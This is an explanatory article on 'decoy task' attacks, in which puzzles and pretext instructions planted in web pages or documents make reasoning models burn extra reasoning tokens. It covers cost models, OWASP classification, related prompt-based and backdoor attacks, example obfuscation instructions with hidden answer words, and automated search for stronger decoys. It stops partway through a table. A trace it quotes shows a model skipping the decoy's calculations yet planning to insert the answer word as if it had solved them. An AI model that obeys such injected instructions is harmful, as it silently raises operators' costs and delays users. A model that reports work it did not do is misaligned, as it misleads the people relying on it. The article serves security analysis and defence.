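# Hidden decoy tasks in untrusted text that make reasoning models do extra work

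## Reasoning tokens, retrieved text and injected instructions

A decoy task is a problem that an attacker plants in a web page, document or code file to make an AI model that reads it spend effort solving it. The problem is harmless, often a puzzle, and unrelated to the user's request. The attack targets reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before their final answer. Those steps take time and cost money, and users often do not see them. When a decoy succeeds, the user still gets a good answer, but the application runs more slowly and the business that runs it pays more.

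### What one request produces

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each request, an application sends the model the developer's instructions, the user's question and any accompanying documents. The model then writes its output one token at a time. An ordinary language model starts its answer immediately, while a reasoning model first writes out working, in which it may split the problem into parts, try an approach, check a result and start again. It then uses this working as context for its answer. The tokens in the working are called reasoning tokens, and the complete working for one request is called the reasoning trace.

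The trace can be much longer than the answer. One example in OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models* has 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens. Reasoning took up 1,024 of the output tokens, leaving about 160 for the answer.

Providers charge for reasoning tokens as output, whether or not the customer can read them. OpenAI does not release the raw trace, only a summary on request. According to Anthropic's *Thinking* page, a second model summarises Claude's trace, recent Claude models omit the summary unless the developer asks for it, and the customer pays for the full trace in every case. Both companies report the number of reasoning tokens in the usage record of each response, so an operator can see that a request ran long but cannot read the raw trace to find out exactly why.

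OpenAI says the trace can range from a few hundred reasoning tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the complexity of the problem. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude adjusts its reasoning to each input, so a simple factual question may get none, while a multistep maths problem or a tricky bug gets a lot. Developers can use a reasoning effort setting to ask the model to reason less or more, but Anthropic describes this as soft guidance, unlike a hard cap on total tokens.

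This flexibility saves tokens on simple questions, but it also makes decoys possible. The length of the trace depends on the complexity of the whole input, so a hard problem in an attached document can lengthen it just as a hard question from the user can.

### How outside text reaches the model

A model on its own can draw only on its training, which goes out of date and does not include a company's private files. Applications usually address this with retrieval-augmented generation, fetching documents relevant to the question and giving the model both. Suppose someone asks a travel assistant when a museum opens on Sundays. The application searches the web, picks the museum's page and two forum threads, and copies the relevant passages into the model's input next to the question. Coding assistants that read a repository and agents that open web pages take in outside text in much the same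 way.

Anyone with a forum account could have written part of that input. That part is untrusted context, meaning text or images that someone other than the user or developer could have created or altered.

The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's message and any retrieved text as a single sequence of tokens. Applications usually label each part with its source, but the labels are tokens in the same sequence. Language models lack the separation found in a well-built database query, where the command and the data are sent separately and a command typed into the name field is not executed. Their training teaches them to act on instructions written in ordinary prose, and a sentence in a retrieved page can have exactly the same form as a sentence from the user. The model may or may not act on it, depending on its learned behaviour.

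Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, named the resulting attack indirect prompt injection. Its instructions are planted in content the model reads rather than typed by the user. They compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code. In one of their tests, with the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, text on a web page affected the model even though a person looking at the page could not see it. They described other routes, including emails that an assistant reads automatically and code that a completion tool imports. The attacker doesn't need a login to the victim's system in any of these cases.

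Most of the threats on their list involve the model doing something harmful, such as leaking data or steering the user to a scam. The list also includes denial of service, in which planted text makes the model useless to the user, who would notice the problem fairly quickly.

### The attack and its formal goal

*OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) uses the same delivery method, but its aim is to make the model do extra work. In the February 2025 version of the attack, the adversary picks a problem that takes a reasoning model many steps, such as a Sudoku, and inserts it into a page that an application is likely to retrieve, along with instructions to solve it. The model works through the problem in its reasoning trace, then answers the user's question correctly without mentioning it. Because the decoy contains nothing dangerous, a safety filter that looks for harmful content has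 nothing to detect. A 2026 revision of the paper differs from the February 2025 version in some important results.

The goal has a compact formal statement. Let q be the user's question and z the clean document. Given both, the model returns a reasoning trace r and an answer y. The attacker cannot touch q but can replace z with an altered document z′, after which the model returns r′ and y′. Kumar and colleagues set two conditions. The new trace must be far longer than the old one, and the new answer must stay similar to the old one and carry no sign of the alteration. With slightly simplified notation, the objective is:

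z′ = arg max E[ length(r′) | y′ ≈ y ], over all altered versions of z that keep y′ ≈ y

The attacker looks for the altered document that maximizes the expected length of the model's reasoning while keeping the answer close to the original. The formula uses an expectation because the model samples its output, so its reasoning trace can vary between runs. An attacker who does not know the question would presumably also want to average over likely questions, though the formula does not include this.

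The definition covers only documents that preserve the answer. Without this restriction, the conditional expectation would ignore every run in which the answer changed, so a decoy that changed nine answers in ten could still score well on the tenth. The definition compares the model's answer with its own earlier answer, not with the truth, so an attack can meet it on a question that the model would have got wrong anyway. Anyone testing for the attack also needs a rule for scoring what counts as "similar".

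### Older attacks on a system's workload

Attacks that make a system do extra work without making its output wrong are much older than language models. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, started from the gap between a program's usual running time and its worst case. Their main target was the hash table, which sorts items into numbered buckets by a quick calculation on each item. Normally the items spread across the buckets, and the program finds any of them almost at once. If they all land in the same bucket, the program has to search through that bucket each time, and inserting n items takes on the order of n² steps instead of the usual n.

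With random data this practically never happens, but an attacker can arrange it. Crosby and Wallach needed half an hour of computing to find 46 short strings that the hash function in one version of the programming language Perl reduced to zero. By joining these in threes, they produced about 97,000 different strings that all collided. Perl took almost two hours to load such a set, compared with two seconds for a similar set that did not collide. Some other programs slowed down less. The web cache Squid took 14.57 minutes to process the hostile input and 10.55 minutes to process random input, and one DNS server was less vulnerable because its author had made it stop a search after 100 entries.

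In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to neural networks. They observed that inputs of the same size can take very different amounts of time and energy to process, partly because of how language models split text into tokens. The word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens with a common English dictionary, but a single typing error raises that to seven, and each extra token adds work. A translation model also keeps generating until it emits an end marker, so an input that delays the marker takes more computation. To find such inputs without access to a model's internals, they used a genetic algorithm, which starts from random sentences and repeatedly varies and recombines those that take the most time or energy. A 50-character input found this way raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translator from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds.

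Kumar and colleagues point out that sponge examples did not have to preserve the quality of the output. OverThink adds that requirement, which makes the attack harder to spot because a monitor that checks only the quality of answers will not flag it.

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that slow models down, treats the whole field as a specialised kind of algorithmic complexity attack, with hash collisions among its nearest classical relatives. The comparison is good up to a point, but hash collisions turn proportional growth into quadratic growth, whereas the survey treats the cost of generation as roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so a decoy works by making the model generate many more of them. Crosby and Wallach could also recommend a class of hash functions that was about as fast and provably resistant to their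 collision attack. Reasoning models have no obvious counterpart to that fix, because customers pay for their ability to work longer on harder problems.

### Attacks that need more than a planted document

To plant a decoy, an attacker must be able to write to a source the application reads. Kumar and colleagues also assume that the attacker can test decoys on the target model, or on a substitute if they can't access the target, but the attacker never has to send a request to the victim's application.

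Other attacks that lengthen reasoning need more access. Three work through the user's prompt. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses another model's internal activations to train a model to write short prompts that set off very long reasoning, which the attacker submits through their own accounts. *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a genetic algorithm to delete and swap a problem's premises until it no longer makes sense. This requires no access to the model's internals, but the attacker must control the question. *ExtendAttack* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces characters in a query with numbers in randomly chosen bases, which the model must decode before it can read the query. Two further attacks tamper with the model before it is deployed, which *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) had already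 tried on earlier neural networks. *BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues) requires poisoning part of a model's fine-tuning data, so that an odd phrase in a later prompt triggers a padded trace. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the Deadlock attack, which requires full access to a model's weights. The attacker alters the weights, publishes the model, waits for someone to deploy it and then sends a trigger that keeps it reasoning until it reaches its token limit.

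These attacks also differ in how the reasoning ends. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "overthinking", where the model runs long but stops normally, from "unbounded drift", where it loses the ability to stop. The survey puts OverThink in the first group. OverThink fits there in how it stops, since a model that has solved the puzzle can move on to the answer. It fits less well with the survey's other criterion, that the extra text should stay relevant to the original task, because a decoy is meant to occupy the model with something else.

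Zhu and colleagues note that an attacker could apply ExtendAttack's encoding not only to prompts but also to passages of a public wiki or a document that an application later retrieves. The attack would then need no more access than a decoy does. An auditor looking only for stray puzzles would miss it, because the extra work would come from decoding the document itself.

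## Working out whether an application is exposed and what an attack would cost

An application is exposed to decoy tasks if it gives a reasoning model text that outsiders can edit. How much this matters depends on how often the model reads that text, who pays for its reasoning, and who would notice if it did more reasoning than usual. An operator can answer most of these questions from the application's logs and contracts, without running an attack.

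### What the attacker can and cannot do

Kumar and colleagues assume a fairly limited attacker, who can change a source that the application retrieves but not the user's prompt. The attacker has black-box access to the model, or to a similar one used as a proxy, so they can send it text and read its output but cannot inspect or change its internals.

Hiding the reasoning trace does little to stop an attacker, because the token count returned with each response shows whether a decoy is working. Keeping the model's identity secret likewise offers little protection. In the February 2025 tests, decoys tuned on OpenAI's o1 also lengthened the reasoning of o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, although the effect varied a lot between pairs of models.

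Kumar and colleagues consider attackers who know the user's question, or similar ones, and attackers who have no idea what users ask. A context-agnostic decoy, one general template for any document, works without knowledge of the question. A context-aware decoy is written to fit a particular document and, in the February 2025 version of the paper, requires access to the question. In practice, an attacker can often guess the question. For example, most people who ask an assistant about a museum want to know when it opens, where it is or what it costs.

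### Which sources outsiders can edit, and how often the model reads them

The first step is to list every source of text the application adds to a prompt and note who can write to each. Outsiders can write to public wikis, forums and product reviews, but also to some private sources. A support assistant that searches old tickets reads text that customers wrote, and an email assistant reads whatever anyone sends. A manual that only staff can edit does not count as untrusted, unless the application also retrieves the public comments underneath it.

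Requests that use no outside text are not exposed. Kumar and colleagues give the example of asking for a story about unicorns, whereas summarising what people are saying about Nvidia's stock depends on outside sources.

The next step is to estimate h, the share of requests in which a planted decoy would reach the model. Retrieval logs give an upper bound, which is the share of requests that include any passage an outsider could have edited. An attacker would have to alter every such source to reach that bound, so the few editable pages that the application retrieves most often give a better estimate for a single attacker. If a travel assistant's logs show the same forum thread in one of every 200 requests, a decoy in that thread would give an h of 0.5%. The count should include only requests in which the altered passage itself reaches the model, because many retrieval systems copy selected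 passages rather than whole pages.

A small collection of documents is more exposed than one might expect, since each document turns up in a larger share of requests. How long the decoy stays in place also matters. Volunteers may remove it from a busy wiki article within hours, while a post in an abandoned forum could stay there for years.

### Who pays and who would notice

Consumer chatbots are usually free or have a fixed price, but the computation for one request grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, and the company running the chatbot pays for it. A decoy therefore raises the company's costs without changing its revenue. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in presenting *ThinkTrap*, an attack in which the adversary's own prompts cause extremely long outputs.

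The flat fee also makes the attack harder for users to notice. Users who paid by the token might ask why a simple question had become expensive. Subscribers see only a correct answer, perhaps after a longer wait, unless the application shows the reasoning trace.

Some customers pay for the extra reasoning themselves. OpenAI charges for ChatGPT use by the token under some enterprise agreements, and developers who connect a coding agent to their own API account also pay for the extra tokens. A company that hosts an open-weight model doesn't pay by the token, but it needs more processors and electricity to handle the same number of requests.

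Visitors to the altered page can see the puzzle unless the attacker has hidden it. Kumar and colleagues expect them to dismiss it as junk, like clickbait or a hidden advertisement, especially since the information they came for is still there. The model provider sees a long request, which is normal for a reasoning model, and charges for it.

The operator may miss a rise of a few per cent in the monthly bill but has a good chance of spotting individual requests that were attacked. In the February 2025 tests on SQuAD, a set of questions about short Wikipedia passages, o1's reasoning traces averaged 162 ± 95 tokens without the attack and 7,435 ± 847 with it. A trace that long stands out in an application that answers simple questions, but it could pass for normal use in one that regularly helps with mathematics or debugging.

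### What a decoy adds to the bill

In 2025 o1 cost $60 per million output tokens, so reasoning cost about 1 cent for a clean SQuAD question and about 45 cents for an attacked one.

To find the effect on a whole bill, let N be the number of requests, R the average number of reasoning tokens on clean documents and p the price of one token. Without an attack, reasoning costs NRp. Now suppose that a share h of requests retrieve a decoy, and that each of these uses A times as many reasoning tokens, where A is the amplification factor. The cost becomes:

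NRp(1 − h + hA) = NRp[1 + h(A − 1)]

The reasoning bill therefore rises by h(A − 1). On SQuAD, A is about 46, so the bill rises by about 4.5% if one request in a thousand retrieves a decoy, and by about 45% if one in a hundred does. The forum thread in the travel example would add about 22%. A is an average, so it should include the times when the model ignores the decoy. The formula assumes that the affected questions would normally need about as much reasoning as the rest.

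The price p cancels out of the percentage, but the loss in dollars depends on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $40, and OpenAI charges $10 for GPT-6 Sol. The table applies these prices to o1's token counts from SQuAD. It shows only the effect of price, because newer models may reason more or less about the same decoy.

| Model | Output price per million tokens | Reasoning cost, clean | Reasoning cost, attacked | Extra cost per million requests, h = 0.1% | Extra cost per million requests, h = 1% |
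|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (2025 price) | $60 | 1.0 cents | 44.6 cents | $436 | $4,360 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | 0.8 cents | 37.2 cents | $364 | $3,640 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | 0.6 cents | 29.7 cents | $291 | $2,910 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $10 | 0.2 cents | 7.4 cents | $73 | $730 |

These sums are modest for a business that handles a million requests. A decoy becomes a serious expense when the application retrieves it often, or when margins are so thin that a few hundred dollars per million requests matters.

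An operator whose application reads long documents should expect an attack to raise the total bill by a much smaller factor than it raises reasoning tokens, because the bill also includes input tokens. FreshQA, another question set in the February 2025 tests, comes with much longer Wikipedia text, so each request to o1 had about 7,300 input tokens, priced at $15 per million. The attack multiplied the reasoning tokens by about 13, but the price of the complete request rose from about 15 cents to 55 cents, less than four times as much. On SQuAD, where the passages are short, the complete request became about 33 times as expensive.

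A can also be large because the original question was easy. In the 2026 revision, o1 used between about 7,100 and 7,700 reasoning tokens under attack on all five sets of questions, while its average without the attack ranged from 160 to 1,300. When A varies this much, it is safer to estimate how many tokens a decoy adds and multiply that by the price per token and the number of affected requests.

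The attacker's costs are small and mostly come before the attack. Testing a decoy 100 times on o1 would cost about $45 in reasoning at the 2025 price. The operator would lose the same amount after roughly 100 retrievals and would keep losing money until someone removed the decoy. That money goes to the model provider, not the attacker.

### A claimed 16-fold price rise

In the 2026 revision, Kumar and colleagues argue that attacks on successive Claude models have become more expensive. Under the same type of attack, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 1,710 reasoning tokens and Fable 5 used 3,900. They add that Fable 5 costs more than 16 times as much per million tokens, $50 compared with $3.

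This appears to compare an output price with an input price. Anthropic lists Fable 5.1 at $10 for input and $50 for output, and according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the base price had not changed from the previous model. The revision does not label the $3, but it is very probably the older model's input price. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input on its Fable models, so an output price of $3 would imply an input price of only 60 cents.

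The input price rose about 3.3-fold between the two models, from $3 to $10. If output prices rose in the same proportion, the reasoning for an attacked request became about eight times as expensive, including the effect of the longer trace. Using the 16-fold figure instead would give a 38-fold increase. The price has since fallen by a fifth with Fable 5.2. The comparison also crosses product lines, since Anthropic still sells Sonnet models alongside the more expensive Fable.

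Other prices in the paper need checking too. In the February 2025 version, Kumar and colleagues list DeepSeek's input price as $3.00 and its output price as $2.19, even though they have just explained that output costs significantly more than input.

### Slow answers, queues and empty responses

A longer trace delays the answer. At 100 tokens per second, for example, 162 reasoning tokens take under two seconds and 7,435 take more than a minute. That delay is annoying in a research tool, but it can break a voice assistant or any application with a short timeout. Operators using Fable 5.2 can reduce the delay with Anthropic's fast mode, which runs up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price per token.

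Long requests also hold up other users, because providers and companies that host their own models have limited computing capacity. Queueing theory gives a rough idea of the effect. For a server that handles one request at a time, with requests arriving at random, the average wait is:

W = λE[S²] / 2(1 − λE[S])

Here λ is the rate at which requests arrive and S is the time each one takes. Since S is squared, a few very long requests add much more to the wait than to the bill. If a server is busy half the time and its clean requests all take equally long, making one request in a thousand run 46 times as long raises the total work by only 4.5% but more than triples the average wait. Large services process many requests side by side, which makes this effect much smaller, so the formula better fits a small company with one or two machines.

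Reasoning models can overload a service without any attack. Zhang and colleagues' survey gives the example of DeepSeek-R1's launch, when heavy traffic and an underestimate of the computation its reasoning needed saturated the available capacity and disrupted the service. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2025 Associated Press story in which DeepSeek said it had suffered "large-scale malicious attacks", so ordinary traffic may not fully explain its problems at the time. Neither account mentions decoys.

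An attacked request can also fail completely. Applications often limit output tokens, which include both the reasoning and the answer. If the reasoning uses up the limit, the model stops before it writes the answer, and the provider still charges for the reasoning. For example, o1 needs about 200 tokens to reason about and answer a clean SQuAD question. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, an attacked question would hit the limit partway through the decoy, and the operator would pay 24 cents at o1's 2025 price for an empty response. If the application then retried automatically, it would probably retrieve the same page and incur the same charge again.

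An empty response does not meet OverThink's formal goal, which requires the answer to stay similar, and users will notice it. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a service may not mind. A lower limit reduces the maximum cost of a request to the operator but makes empty responses more likely.

### How OWASP classes the risk

The closest category in the 2025 list of risks for language model applications from OWASP, an open-source security community, is *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*. OWASP defines it as allowing users to run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", with consequences that include financial loss, degraded service and outages. The category covers queries designed to be unusually demanding, as well as "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up the bill of a service that pays by usage.

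Decoys have these effects, but in OWASP's 2025 scenarios the attacker sends the requests, sometimes in large numbers. With a decoy, ordinary users send the requests at their usual rate. The entry recommends limiting requests per user, but this would not identify the attacker, who may never have used the application. Limiting input size would not help much either, because the attack added only about 340 tokens to each o1 request in the February 2025 tests.

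OWASP (2026) has since released a new edition of the list. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post by the security vendor Invicti, unbounded consumption has moved up to sixth place and the entry now covers resource drain from reasoning models. The entry, as Invicti quotes it, now focuses on attackers who "can trigger disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves", including through manipulated workflows. This describes decoys much better than the 2025 wording did.

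The delivery method falls under a different category, prompt injection, which is first on both lists. An auditor should probably record a decoy under both prompt injection and consumption. Otherwise, people reviewing prompt injection may look only for leaked data and harmful actions, and people reviewing consumption may look only for users who send too many requests.

### Whether anyone has used decoys in practice

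There appears to be no documented case of an attacker using decoy tasks against a live application. The results Kumar and colleagues report come from experiments in which they altered the documents, images and code files themselves.

OWASP's incident data does not fill the gap. Invicti says the 2026 edition draws on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, but it does not mention any decoys among them. These databases are unlikely to include decoy attacks anyway, because they mainly record flaws in particular products, and a puzzle in a forum post is not a flaw in the forum's software. The victim may also have nothing to report except a larger bill, because the model's answers were correct.

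Cases may also be lacking because the attacker doesn't profit directly. A competitor or someone with a grudge could still have a motive, and related attacks offer a clearer reward. Zhang and colleagues describe LeechHijack, which adds work to an AI agent's reasoning so that the agent covertly does computation the attacker wants while its output still looks normal. In OverThink, by contrast, the attacker doesn't need the solution to the decoy task and tells the model to keep it out of the answer.

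## What makes a decoy task expensive and why a model solves it

A decoy works only if the problem takes a lot of reasoning and the model works on it even though the user asked about something else. The attacker meets the first condition by choosing a suitable problem and the second by adding an obfuscation instruction, which gives the model a reason to solve the problem and keeps the solution out of the answer.

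### What six kinds of problem cost

Kumar and colleagues gave six kinds of problem to o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 and counted the reasoning tokens. The problems included Markov decision processes, which were exercises in step-by-step decision-making, and ARC puzzles, in which the solver must find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. They also included problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and trick questions about everyday situations from SimpleBench. The figures come from the February 2025 version of the paper and are unchanged in the 2026 revision.

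| Problem | o1 | o1-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20,588 | 25,561 | 17,092 | 21,080 |
| Markov decision process | 13,331 | 14,400 | 17,067 | 14,932 |
| ARC puzzles | 14,170 | 9,978 | 9,452 | 11,200 |
| IMO 2024 problems | 6,259 | 7,916 | 12,595 | 8,923 |
| SimpleBench | 1,645 | 800 | 3,646 | 2,030 |
| Quantum questions | 550 | 883 | 2,959 | 1,464 |

A Sudoku that an ordinary person might solve took more than twice as many tokens as an Olympiad problem, but the order varies between models. DeepSeek-R1 used almost the same number of tokens on Sudoku and Markov decision processes, and more on Olympiad problems than on ARC puzzles.

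The averages are supposed to cover ten problems of each kind, but the 2024 Olympiad had only six, so that row must include repeats or use fewer problems. A low count also doesn't mean that a model solved the problem efficiently, because it may have stopped before completing a proof or been trained on a published solution.

### Why human difficulty is a poor guide

Conversely, models reason at length about questions that people find trivial. *DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) contains 150 prompts that look slightly complicated but need only a short reply, such as a question that leaves out the facts needed to answer it. Reasoning models produced up to 70 times as many tokens as necessary, measured against the non-reasoning model GPT-4o. Within a limit of 1,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1 handled none of the 50 unanswerable questions correctly, while GPT-4o handled 42% correctly.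 The researchers' colleagues had little trouble with a sample of the prompts.

A prompt can therefore make a model do extra work because it seems to call for reasoning. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) suggests the same is true of robots that read text in their surroundings. Text that raised the apparent need for reasoning reliably slowed them down, while arbitrary text did not.

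In some settings, models reason longer on tasks that people find harder. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) describes earlier work on seven reasoning tasks, including arithmetic and formal logic, in which correlations between the length of a model's reasoning and people's response times ranged from 0.34 to 0.89. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a similar relationship for choosing between explanations, even after controlling for question length. In mathematics, *Don't Overthink it* (2025) found that models reasoned longer on harder benchmark questions. However, *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used invented words, found no general match between the number of reasoning tokens and the demands on people.

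Most of these studies compare items within one kind of task, whereas the decoy table compares different kinds. A hard Sudoku may well take more tokens than an easy one, but that doesn't tell us how either compares with an Olympiad proof. How difficult a suspicious passage looks is therefore a poor guide to how many tokens a model will use on it. An auditor can only find out reliably by running the passage and counting the tokens.

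### Where the steps come from in a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process describes an agent moving between states. At each step the agent chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

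V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], starting from state s

The discount factor γ is usually between 0 and 1. The published decoys leave out the probabilities and instead list a few recorded runs, from which the model has to estimate the values. A tiny example with γ = 0.5 has two states, A and B, and two runs, with each state followed by the reward received there:

- Run 1: A, 4; B, 2; A, 6
- Run 2: B, 2; A, 8

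One method, first-visit Monte Carlo, averages the discounted totals from a state's first appearance in each run. For A, run 1 gives 4 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 6.5 and run 2 gives 8, so the estimate is 7.25. For B, the totals are 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5 and 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6, so the estimate is 5.5.

Every-visit Monte Carlo also counts A's second appearance in run 1, which is worth 6, so its estimate for A is (6.5 + 6 + 8) / 3, or about 6.83. Both estimates are correct for their methods, but a model that has to check whether the methods agree may look for a mistake that isn't there.

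The decoys are larger but no harder to understand. One published by Kumar and colleagues has three states and four runs with 28 rewards in all. Solving it with first-visit Monte Carlo requires 12 discounted totals, which contain 70 terms when written out. A computer program would finish almost instantly, but a language model working in prose has to generate tokens for each term, and more if it checks its sums. Another of their decoys uses the same runs and asks for four methods and a comparison.

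### Is backtracking the reason?

Kumar and colleagues designed their decoys to make a model backtrack repeatedly, returning to an earlier point and trying again. They suggest that the most effective problems have many small steps that the model can check against clear criteria, since each check is another opportunity to backtrack.

The best independent evidence comes from logic puzzles. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 puzzles in which clues determine facts such as who lives in which house and what they drink. The researchers also ran each puzzle through Z3, a conventional solver that records a conflict whenever a contradiction forces it to backtrack. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, OpenAI's o1-preview used about 400 hidden reasoning tokens per conflict. Its token use levelled off above 30 conflicts.

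Sudoku belongs to the same family of problems, so this result is close to the decoy case. The result doesn't show that o1-preview itself backtracked, because its reasoning trace was hidden. Larger puzzles tend to produce more conflicts, but they also give the model more to write down.

*Critical Thinking* (Lee, Rush and Vafa, 2025) treated each task as a simple machine that reads an input and moves between a fixed set of states. For instance, deciding whether 00110 contains an even number of 1s takes five steps and two states, "even" and "odd". The paper varied the number of steps and the number of states to separate these two sources of complexity, and found the reasoning length at which each model was most accurate. Across 11 models, this length had an average correlation of 0.80 with the number of steps but only 0.23 with the number of states. The result supports the idea that many steps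 lengthen reasoning, although it concerns the most accurate length rather than the length a model normally produces, and it does not isolate backtracking.

Markov decision processes don't fit the hypothesis well. A Sudoku solver may have to guess and backtrack, but Monte Carlo estimation is plain arithmetic with no dead ends. Any backtracking there must come from rechecking sums or from doubts about what the problem means.

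A model's doubts about what a decoy task is asking could explain much of the extra reasoning. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which reasoning models got caught in redundant loops when a question lacked an essential premise. Some of the published decoys have such gaps. One asks for temporal-difference learning, which adjusts an estimate after each reward by a fraction called the step size, but does not give a step size. In a trace from the 2026 revision's coding tests, the model stops to work out whether a run ends with a state or a reward.

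Familiarity is another possible explanation. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) argues that the length of a trace reflects how far a problem is from the training data rather than how much computation it needs. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) tested maze-solving models on unfamiliar mazes and found a correlation of only 0.02 between trace length and the work done by a standard search algorithm. These models were trained on records of maze searches, so the result may not apply to commercial reasoning models. Sudoku is also a familiar kind of puzzle, even if each grid is new.

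A proper test would change one property of a decoy at a time. Researchers could compare Sudokus with the same number of empty cells, half of them solvable by deduction alone and half requiring guesses. They could also give a model the same Markov decision process with all its details or with some missing, or in familiar and unfamiliar notation. DeepSeek-R1 would suit this test because its trace is readable, so researchers could count the tokens it uses to revisit earlier work. If backtracking is the main cause of the extra work, the Sudokus that require guesses should take many more tokens, and revisited steps should account for most of the difference.

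### Giving the model a reason to solve the decoy

Reasoning models are fairly good at detecting that a decoy problem is unrelated to the user's question, so inserting one that takes a lot of computation is not enough. Kumar and colleagues therefore consider explicit instructions crucial to a context-agnostic decoy, in which the attacker tells the model to solve the problem first. In a context-aware decoy, the attacker instead claims that the answer to the user's question depends on the solution.

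The obfuscation instruction supplies a pretext and controls what appears in the answer. In several published examples, the pretext is that the result will make the answer "fun and festive for the user". In another, the pretext is that the writer is a teacher who wants students to work out which word represents the answer to their homework.

The model then has to include a word in its answer that depends on the solution. In one decoy, the word must be "true" if the calculated value is greater than 7, and "false" otherwise. In a Sudoku version, it must be "incredible" if the puzzle has a unique solution and "okay" if it does not. The model therefore needs the solution to finish its answer, but the user sees only one extra word.

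The word can be very hard to spot. In a sample answer about the Zodiac Killer, the model writes that the case "remains a true enigma". This answer gets full marks for contextual correctness, which measures how well an answer sticks to the user's question rather than the decoy. In an answer about Mars landings, the model inserts the word more clumsily, adding "And in a fun twist, true". Strictly, both answers break the attack's formal condition that they show no sign of the alteration. Operators could search for stray words like these, but attackers can choose any word.

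### Three responses to a murder mystery

In the 2026 revision, Kumar and colleagues show how much a decoy's wording matters. They attached three different prompts, each with a Markov decision process, to a murder mystery and asked who the killer was.

With the first prompt, the model wrote that the puzzle was unrelated to the story and that someone might be trying to make it do "something unusual". It decided to answer from the story alone. The second prompt required four methods of calculation. The model started on them, decided that one would be "extremely lengthy" and assumed that the results agreed, so it planned to add "true" without completing the calculations. It called the third prompt "strange" but completed the calculation, found that the values were greater than 7 and planned to insert "true".

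The model named the same suspect, Mackenzie, in all three cases, so an operator who checked only the answer could not have told which decoy had worked. The second response also shows that the planted word doesn't prove the model solved the problem. An attacker has to rely on the token count instead.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the third prompt is better balanced, because its instructions seem plausible and its problem is short enough that the model doesn't take a shortcut. However, these are single traces, and the prompts differ in more than their pretexts. The third required one method of calculation, so the model may have completed it because there was less to do. Measuring the effect of the pretext would require keeping the problem fixed, changing only the instruction, and running each version many times.

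### Searching for more expensive decoys

An attacker can improve a handwritten decoy automatically. The February 2025 version of the paper uses a method called ICL-Genetic. ICL stands for in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. The search works as follows:

1. A language model writes several variants of a decoy.
2. The target model answers a question with each variant in its context.
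3. Each variant receives a score of log₁₀(A), where A is the amplification factor, so a tenfold increase scores 1.
4. The search discards variants that don't increase the reasoning or that change the answer.
5. The best variants become examples for the next round.

The logarithm keeps a few extreme results from dominating the examples. The search was much better at refining a decoy than at inventing one. On five FreshQA questions, a handwritten context-agnostic template multiplied o1's reasoning by 9.7. The search multiplied it by only 1.47 without the template and by 18.1 when it started from the template.

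A model's reasoning varies from run to run, so if the search tests each variant once and keeps those with the highest scores, it will tend to pick some that scored high by chance.

ICL-Evolve, the method in the 2026 revision, retests promising variants to check whether their earlier success was real. It scores each variant by the average logarithm of the tokens used. Each test of a new variant leaves one fewer for retesting old ones, and the method treats this choice as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown rewards.

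The average logarithm favours consistent decoys, even over some with a higher expected cost. Suppose one decoy uses 8,000 tokens in each of two runs, while another uses 1,000 and then 19,000. The second has the higher ordinary average, 10,000, and would cost an operator more. The first has the higher average logarithm, 3.90 compared with 3.64, so the search would rank it higher.

Kumar and colleagues found ICL-Evolve too expensive to test at large scale and used handwritten decoys for their largest comparison. An attacker needs to spend less, since one good decoy may be enough.

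Many attacks on AI models use gradients instead of trial and error. They calculate how a small change to the input would affect a target, such as the probability of a particular output, and adjust the input accordingly. This requires the model's weights, which a black-box attacker does not have. Trace length is also hard to target with gradients because it is a whole number known only after the model has sampled the entire trace, and there is no fixed output to aim for. The method is still possible in some settings, and Kumar and colleagues cite a gradient-based attack that uses access to a model's internals.

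### Whether decoys transfer between models

The table gives amplification factors for decoys tuned on one model and tested on another. The factors come from the February 2025 version and are based on the same small set of FreshQA questions. The 2026 revision repeats them.

| Tuned on | Tested on o1 | Tested on o1-mini | Tested on DeepSeek-R1 |
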